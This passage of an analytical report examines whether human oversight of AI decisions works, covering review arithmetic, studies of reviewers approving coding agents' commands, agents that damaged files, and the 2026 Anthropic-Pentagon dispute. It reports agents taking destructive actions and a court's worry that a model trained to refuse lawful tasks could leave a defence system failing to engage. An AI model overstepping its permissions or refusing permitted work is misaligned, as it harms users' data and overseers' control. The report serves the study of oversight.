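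A document also cannot show that publishing it changed anyone's trust. An applicant to a company that uses X0PA has probably never read a Singaporean government framework, so she would hardly be aware of the limit.

### What large companies disclose

Most large American companies publish nothing about human oversight of AI. In August 2026, Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies for disclosures on nine AI topics, including harm prevention, data protection and effects on jobs.

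| Finding | Companies |
|---|---|
| Disclose board oversight of AI | 26% |
| Publish a policy that mentions protecting personal data or privacy | 23% |
| Publish a policy that mentions human oversight | 14% |
| Publish a policy that addresses preventing harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |
| Disclose nothing on any of the nine topics | 498 companies |
| Disclose something on all nine | 1 company (Salesforce) |

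The 14% is about 140 companies, but fewer than that have published a limit. A policy counts if it mentions human oversight, so a sentence about "keeping humans in charge" qualifies even if it names no decisions. Board oversight differs from human control of individual decisions, because directors who discuss AI every quarter may still leave each loan or claim to software. Board oversight was all that 119 companies disclosed.

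An earlier Just Capital review in 2026 found mentions of human oversight at 27 of 110 companies, or 25%. Nearly all of those companies were included because they ranked highly for responsible conduct, which made them more likely to have a policy, so this result doesn't mean that disclosure has since fallen.

A company that publishes no limits may still have them. In the KPMG survey from September 2026, 49% of organisations said they had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide alone. The two samples differ, and executives may describe their own firms too favourably, but the gap between 49% and 14% suggests that many limits exist only in internal documents.

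More disclosure wouldn't necessarily be better. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) reports a worry that voluntary principles let companies comply superficially and amount to window dressing.

### Shareholders and proxy advisers

Investors can press for more by putting a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Few such proposals on AI have come close to passing. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that shareholders had filed 18 AI proposals at major American companies by 30 June 2026, of which 13 reached a vote. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier.

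Other counts show higher support because they treat the votes differently. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by Majority Action, a group that campaigns on such votes, measures support among independent shareholders. By that measure, 8 of 18 proposals in 2025 got more than 20% support, and 5 got more than 30%. The difference matters most at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes, such as Alphabet, Google's parent company, where founders control 52.9% of the votes.

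Even so, the founders' votes don't explain the weakest results. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that a proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%. If the founders opposed it and all shareholders voted, it won only about 8% of the other votes. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders were reluctant to overrule a board without a clear problem to fix, and adds that audit committees may already have too much to do. So the result could reflect trust in Alphabet's board as easily as indifference to AI.

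Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, but much of the latest drop probably comes from a different mix of proposals. Where shareholders voted on the same proposal in both 2025 and 2026, support barely changed. A proposal about the data used to train AI got 9.9% and then 10.2% at Meta, and 12.4% and then 12.3% at Alphabet.

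Shareholder votes also don't reflect all the pressure investors put on companies. The US securities regulator stopped giving companies substantive guidance on which proposals they may leave off the ballot, and Mishra thinks this pushed some investors into private negotiations.

Few of these proposals concern who makes high-stakes decisions. Those in 2026 were mostly about board oversight, data use, misinformation, and effects on workers and the environment, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026). The low votes are therefore weak evidence about whether investors want a person to review refused loans.

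Proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote, could put that question on the agenda. Before the 2026 season the largest, ISS, asked whether companies should use a global framework for managing AI risk. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that 58% of investors thought the time was right, while 84% of the other respondents thought it was too early. ISS's rival Glass Lewis plans to replace its single set of recommendations with four perspectives from September 2027, ranging from one that gives successful managers more leeway to one focused on sustainability. Investors who choose different perspectives could then get different recommendations on the same company, according to Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026). A bank that publishes strict limits on its lending software might satisfy some shareholders but have to defend the cost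 to others.

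## How human review performs in deployed systems

To justify the cost of its loan officers, a bank needs to know whether they improve its decisions. Officers can correct the software's errors but can also overturn its correct decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. After review, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced:

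final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the software at Ana's bank is wrong 5% of the time. Hurried officers catch 30% of its errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions. Careful officers catch 60% and wrongly overturn 1%.

| Per 10,000 decisions | No review | Hurried officers | Careful officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 150 | 300 |
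| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 190 | 95 |
| Errors after review | 500 | 540 | 295 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 340 | 395 |

If officers approved every software decision without looking, the error rate would be 5%. Careful officers cut it to about 3%, while hurried officers raise it to 5.4%. The two groups overrule the software almost equally often, in 3.4% and 4.0% of cases, so Ana couldn't tell from a published override rate which kind of officer her bank employs.

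Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that officers overturn, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. When the software is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 19 correct decisions for every error, so officers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct decision. Careful officers are 60 times as likely, but hurried officers are only 15 times as likely, so hurried review adds errors.

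This gets harder as AI becomes more accurate. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, the ratio must exceed 99, and the careful officers would raise the error rate to 1.4%. Their behaviour would probably change too. Officers who seldom see errors may stop looking for them, but they may also overturn fewer correct decisions.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they often aren't. Blocking a harmless computer command wastes a few seconds, while approving a dangerous one can wipe a database. If missing an error does five times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the ratio at a 5% error rate only has to exceed 3.8 for review to help, and even the hurried officers meet that threshold.

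### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many rules assume that human reviewers will be careful. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and concluded that little evidence supports this assumption. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

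Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage organizations to add human review in name only. Giving people discretion to overrule an algorithm helps only if they use it well, and Green finds that they typically use it in harmful ways. It is also difficult to make review "meaningful". Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

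Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, call this an "empty cycle of oversight". They paid people online to predict whether borrowers would default and whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Seeing an algorithm's prediction made people more accurate in almost every case, but they couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was. When it suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have predicted, it influenced them 26% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. The participants weren't judges or loan officers, so the experiments don't show how often these problems occur in courts or banks.

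Green also argues that oversight rules make bad algorithms easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have a reason to use a score only if it may change a sentence, in which case someone has to catch its errors.

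Some software is so inaccurate that human review can't catch enough of its errors. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives who caught 90% of the errors in 100 matches would still accept about ten wrong matches and at most four correct ones. Green would ban police use of face recognition.

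### Child-protection workers who caught errors

Child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A glitch fed some wrong information into the scores, which let researchers see whether workers noticed.

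*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores on workers' screens with the scores the software should have produced. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

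Workers also overrode the software when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. A very high score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but workers declined 34% of these overall and 43% of those that the glitch had wrongly triggered.

However, workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The study also measured whether they noticed incorrect inputs, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated prediction is wrong. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, whereas the participants in Zurich whose changes made predictions worse saw only the model's inputs.

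In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in another American county, in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For randomly chosen families, they could also consult the algorithm's score but were free to ignore it. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families whether or not they could see the score. The teams' notes suggest that the tool freed them to think about how a family's circumstances had changed.

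This result shows that the algorithm helped social workers, but companies that promise human review need to know whether reviewers improve on the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't test that directly, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. They instead estimated how it would perform, and concluded that social workers using the algorithm would probably do better. That estimate is less certain than the fall in admissions, but it is good evidence that Green's pessimism doesn't apply everywhere.

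### Courts, hospitals and hiring

Judges also have expertise, authority and information that the software lacks, but they have a worse record. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also tended to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of these overrides are justified, since a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out. But judges also have a reason to err towards detention, because they may face public criticism if someone they release commits a crime, while hardly anyone notices a needless detention.

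Police officers in London made the opposite mistake, judging face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In terms of the formula, the judges seem to have overturned too many good recommendations and the officers seem to have caught too few bad ones, so the two groups would need different remedies.

Researchers have run many trials of algorithms that assist doctors, but have seldom studied how doctors' behaviour changes as they get used to them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them medical. Only 51 of the 274 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. Doctors may come to rely on a tool too much, or see so many alerts that they ignore them all.

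Wang and Baiocchi propose separately measuring the software's immediate effect, the effect of habituation, and the loss of users' own skill. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly without software, 88% when they first use it, and 84% after a year. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points, which is all that a trial ending in the first week would measure. Habituation then reduces the gain by 4 points. If the hospital switches the software off and the same doctors get only 76% right, their own skill has also declined, lowering their unaided accuracy by 4 points.

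Employers seldom publish comparable figures on hiring, but the formula shows where review can't help. The employer with 600 applicants let its software reject 450 before the manager saw any applications. She can't catch any wrongful rejections among those 450, however carefully she reads the other 150, so *d* is zero for those errors.

### People supervising AI agents

Coding agents produce unusually detailed records of human supervision because they often ask for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

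Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

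The testers caught six commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, which also lets its product work with fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode and may have picked different modes for different kinds of work.

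The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the results, Willison (2026) points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

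As users gain experience with a coding agent, they shift from approving each action (a human in the loop) toward monitoring the agent and intervening (a human on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%.

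Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many had little to do with safety. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although more can go wrong in a complex task. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it had no information on whether a customer's staff checked the results later.

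People who review code written by AI agents become more lenient over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had proposed for public software projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

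Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable increase in trust, because reviewers commented less as well as approving more. But reviewers would also be expected to comment less if the agents' code had fewer faults. The data show that scrutiny changed, but because the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, they could not tell whether more bad code got through.

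The same person can also review some parts of an agent's work less carefully than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete files or expose passwords even when its code is flawless, so reviewing the code won't necessarily reveal the damage.

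### Why reviewers miss errors

The most obvious cause of weak review is the number of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

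Even a patient reviewer can't judge a request that leaves out information the decision depends on. In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short command can run a long script, so the user approves instructions they haven't seen. A loan officer has the same problem if her screen shows Ana's 8% chance of default but not the parental leave that led to that estimate.

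Automation bias can persist even when the evidence is plainly visible. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Knowing about the dangers doesn't reliably help either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than others did. They may have learned of the problems because they used agents more freely.

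Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to stay in practice, and a bank could have its officers judge some applications without seeing the software's estimate. This would also show how well the officers perform alone.

A loan officer may spot an error in the software's recommendation and still let it stand. If her manager counts completed files, calling the applicant makes her look slow. If she approves a loan that the software would have refused and the applicant defaults, everyone can see that she overruled it. She therefore has a personal reason to agree with the software, even though she may be blamed for its mistakes, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

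### Conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk reliably. The table applies them to the officer who reviews Ana's application.

| Condition | What the officer needs | How the bank could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to stop the refusal before it takes effect | The software has already sent the letter |
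| Epistemic access | Ana's records and a chance to ask about the gap in her income | The screen shows only the 8% estimate |
| Self-control | Enough time and rest to concentrate | She has 500 files to review that day |
| Fitting intentions | A reason to want the right decision | Her bonus depends on speed |

The officer has to meet all four conditions. If a bank gave her full authority but only a minute per file, her results would probably match those of the hurried officers.

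Researchers who think better design can make oversight work have concentrated on these conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that reviewers need motivation as well as understanding and control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats oversight as a job that has to meet reviewers' psychological needs, and describes six changes its researchers designed for a reviewing interface during a three-month study. A better interface could show the officer that Ana was on parental leave, but it couldn't shorten the officer's queue.

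Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. The least demanding form of oversight is taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, and having a person and an AI together outperform either one alone is harder still. The child-protection teams seem to have managed this with only minutes for each decision, perhaps because they had their own information and could discuss it with colleagues.

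Green accepts that design can help. One promising method is to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, so they can compare the two. Green also wants researchers to evaluate an existing rule that requires staff to give written reasons for overruling the algorithm. That rule could backfire because it makes agreeing less work than disagreeing.

Green and the advocates of better design disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want evidence that a particular form of oversight works. They differ mainly on what an agency should do without that evidence. Green would not let it use the algorithm for high-stakes decisions, and even with evidence would require public review and approval before it could start. Few companies would accept both conditions, but a bank could meet the first by testing whether its officers catch mistakes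 before it promises customers that they will.

Such a test need not be large. If officers catch around 30% of errors, a bank could estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points by slipping 80 files with known errors into their queue. Estimating a 2% rate of wrongful overrides to within one percentage point would take about 750 correct files. If the known errors don't resemble real ones, the test might overstate the share of errors that officers catch.

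### Audits, sampling and appeals

A bank that can't review every decision well may do better to review fewer. Suppose it refuses 20,000 applicants a year and gives officers one minute to review each refusal, or 333 hours in total. In the same time, they could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 files. If the bank picked those files at random and found that 5% of the refusals were wrong, the true error rate would probably be within 1.4 percentage points of that. The sample could also expose an error that the software keeps repeating.

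The other 19,000 people would get no individual review, so the bank could no longer say that an officer reads every refusal. Promising to examine one refusal in 20 thoroughly is less reassuring, though doing so may lead to fewer mistakes.

Officers can correct more errors if the bank sends them the files that the software is especially likely to get wrong, such as those with an unexplained gap in income. If the software is wrong about 20% of these files, even the hurried officers would cut the error rate to 15.6%. The bank would still need to check some files at random, because software can give wrong answers with high confidence in cases that look ordinary.

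Appeals can also direct attention to likely errors, because applicants know things about their own lives that the bank doesn't. But Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. Appeals can also be slow, and a patient who got the wrong drug may not be able to wait.

Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight, each of which can catch problems the others would miss. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, while developers look for patterns across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can require them to retrain the system.

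For software agents, restricting what the agent can do may be more effective than asking for approval more often. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, over half of the responses were about firm boundaries, visible actions or changes that people can undo. An agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, even if its supervisor is too tired to review its actions carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run live services.

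### Confidence without safety

A bank can promise human review whether its officers review decisions carefully or hurriedly. The job seekers who strongly preferred a human decision-maker didn't know whether the human lowered the system's error rate, and the German bank's customers apparently didn't expect a banker to make the advice more accurate. A bank with hurried officers could therefore gain as much trust as one with careful officers, while making more errors than if it relied on the system alone.

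The promise of human review can also make a bank less cautious about its software. Suppose managers would normally insist on a 5% error rate, but accept 8% because officers will review every decision. The hurried officers would correct some errors, but 7.4% of the final decisions would still be wrong, so applicants would be worse off than with the better software and no review. Green calls this a false sense of security, and customers may share it. If Ana believes that an officer has read her file carefully, she has less reason to ask how the bank reached its decision or to appeal.

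To give Ana good grounds for trust, the bank would have to publish how many errors its officers catch, how many correct decisions they overturn, and how long they spend on each file. An outside auditor could check these figures by running the test with known errors. She could then base her trust on how well the officers do their job, which she can't learn just from knowing that the bank employs them.

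## Cases in which limits were kept, broken or withdrawn

Firms seldom publish how well their reviewers perform, so stakeholders mostly learn how a firm treats its limits from the news, such as when it refuses an important customer, ends up in court, or brings back staff it had replaced.

A single case can disprove the claim that clear limits are sufficient for trust. Emails and court filings from these cases also reveal motives that a survey can't. But a case can't show how much a limit changes trust on average, because nobody can observe the same firm at the same time without the limit. Famous cases are also atypical, because newspapers don't report on a bank whose officers carefully review every refusal and whose customers are content.

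### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, lost its Pentagon business in 2026 after it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always included both bans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans.

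Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the company's limits on surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop, on the grounds that today's AI is not reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

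Only the limit on weapons leaves a decision to a person. The limit on surveillance would apply even if an analyst approved every search.

Neither outsiders nor Anthropic could check whether the Pentagon respected either limit. The district court found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A ban on *fully* autonomous weapons also leaves room for nominal review, since an operator who spent two seconds on each target would still be a human in the loop. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, the arms-control campaigner Peter Asaro points to Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to generate long lists of targets for a human operator to approve.

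On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. That night, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems.

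### Consumers and their apps

The market research firm Sensor Tower collected U.S. data on the two companies' apps. The table shows each day's change from the day before, as reported in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) and *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal* (Qazinform). A dash means neither article gives a figure.

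| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | – | +775% | +100% |

Claude's downloads roughly doubled between Thursday and Saturday. On Saturday, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). ChatGPT's downloads fell by much less than Claude's rose. Saturday's drop cancelled out Friday's rise, and Sunday's downloads were about 6% below Thursday's.

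The 295% rise in uninstalls is relative to a normal day, when few people delete the app, so the share of users who deleted it was still small. If one user in 5,000 deletes it on a typical day, about four in 5,000 did so that Saturday.

The order of events helps a little in explaining the rise in Claude downloads. Anthropic refused on Thursday and OpenAI's deal came late on Friday, so most of Friday's rise can't be a reaction to the deal. People could have been responding to Anthropic's limits or to the publicity from Trump's attack that afternoon. But ChatGPT's downloads also rose on Friday, so some of the increase may have been general interest in AI. Saturday, after OpenAI's deal, was the first day that Claude's downloads rose while ChatGPT's fell.

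Users had other reasons to switch. A boycott called QuitGPT had begun in early February over political donations by OpenAI's president and over the US immigration agency's use of OpenAI's technology, according to The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026). Anthropic had also released two new models that month. Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimated that Claude's weekly downloads were about 20 times their January level, but warned that the dispute might not be the only cause.

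*Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Clash Over Military Use of AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI's deal also set limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, OpenAI therefore promised human control over more decisions than Anthropic did, but people still deleted ChatGPT.

The signalling argument offers an explanation. People had more reason to believe Anthropic, which had put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk to keep its limits, than OpenAI, which announced its limits along with a new contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, and OpenAI then tightened its terms on surveillance. But some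 users probably objected to any deal with the Pentagon or the Trump administration, whatever its limits.

It is unclear how long the effect lasted. On 2 March, Claude was still downloaded more than ChatGPT, about 149,000 times to 124,000, according to estimates in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026). By June, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen below 50% for the first time, and both Claude and Google's Gemini were gaining users (Sunil, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*). ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

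Gemini's growth makes it hard to credit Anthropic's limits for this. Google had already agreed to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, so people who moved to Gemini were not rewarding a company for refusing to loosen them. To find out whether the limits won lasting customers, someone would have to compare how many people who installed Claude that weekend kept using it with how many did so after installing it in an ordinary week.

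### Business customers, investors and employees

Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, according to Scientific American, and they reacted much less favourably than consumers. Over 100 of them contacted Anthropic to express what the district court's order calls "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and the consequences of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

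Mondaq (2026) describes contractors certifying that they did not use Claude and rebuilding their software around other models. These customers were reacting to the government's penalties and may have had no objection to the limits. A contractor could admire Anthropic's refusal and still leave to protect its own government work. Some customers may therefore have trusted Anthropic more while relying on it less, but we can't tell how many from the loss of business.

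Investors raised similar concerns with Anthropic in the spring. Yet when the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, its shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next morning they were trading at around $87 before the market opened. That day a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Neither price movement shows what investors thought of the limits, because they were also buying a share of a fast-growing company, and newly listed shares often swing widely.

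Some employees of Anthropic's competitors wanted the same limits for their own companies. More than 100 Google workers asked for them in a letter to the company's chief scientist, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Nearly 500 employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter supporting a united front. The signers were not a random sample, and we don't know the views of the many thousands of other employees at these companies.

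People could support a limit without trusting the company that set it. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants government agencies to ban generative AI from controlling weapons. But she told the Associated Press that Anthropic had "caused this mess" by exaggerating what its technology could do, and she saw the company's limit as a belated warning about its software.

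### Why the limits worried the Pentagon

The Pentagon could object to Anthropic's limits even if it did not want to do anything they prohibited. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a military system depends on Claude, officers need to know in advance that it will work, which is harder when the supplier decides which lawful uses to allow.

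An incident in January had already raised this worry. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the defence contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic denied that the question signalled disapproval, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. But an officer planning another raid might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to that one.

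The limits also needed interpretation. An unnamed official complained of a "considerable gray area" and said the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use separately. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, says "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance means. Asaro suspects that the complaint about gray areas could also be an excuse from people who want the prohibited uses but won't say so.

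Exceptions could make things worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have to wait for a company's permission. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

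In a brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) replied that it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon installs it on classified systems, so it could not switch the model off or alter it. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The lack of access answers the fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but does not fully answer the fear that it might train a future model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests are more likely to reveal a common refusal than one that occurs only in an unusual battle.

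The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, bases its objection on accountability, since voters can hold a president responsible for a war but can't vote out Anthropic's chief executive. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company can't expect the benefits of a place in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

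These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei acknowledged it had the right to do, but weaker reasons for treating Anthropic as a security threat. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for over a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

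Anthropic's refusal could both attract consumers and alienate the Pentagon because integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it, depends on whether the person judging a company accepts its principles. Many consumers accepted Anthropic's principles, so they saw the refusal as evidence of integrity. The Pentagon did not accept that a supplier should limit lawful military operations, so each sign of Anthropic's commitment made the company look less trustworthy to it.

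### Two rulings on the same dispute

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges reviewed | The orders of 27 February and a designation under a military procurement law | A second designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
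| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the limits make Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, the Pentagon had enough reason to think so |
| Practical effect | Ended the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work |

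In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had based its reasoning on a four-page memorandum by Michael and had since abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to installed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) stresses that the ruling still allows the Pentagon to buy from another company.

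The judges in Washington gave more weight to reliability. According to MeriTalk, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Claude had refused tasks for government users before, in one known case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

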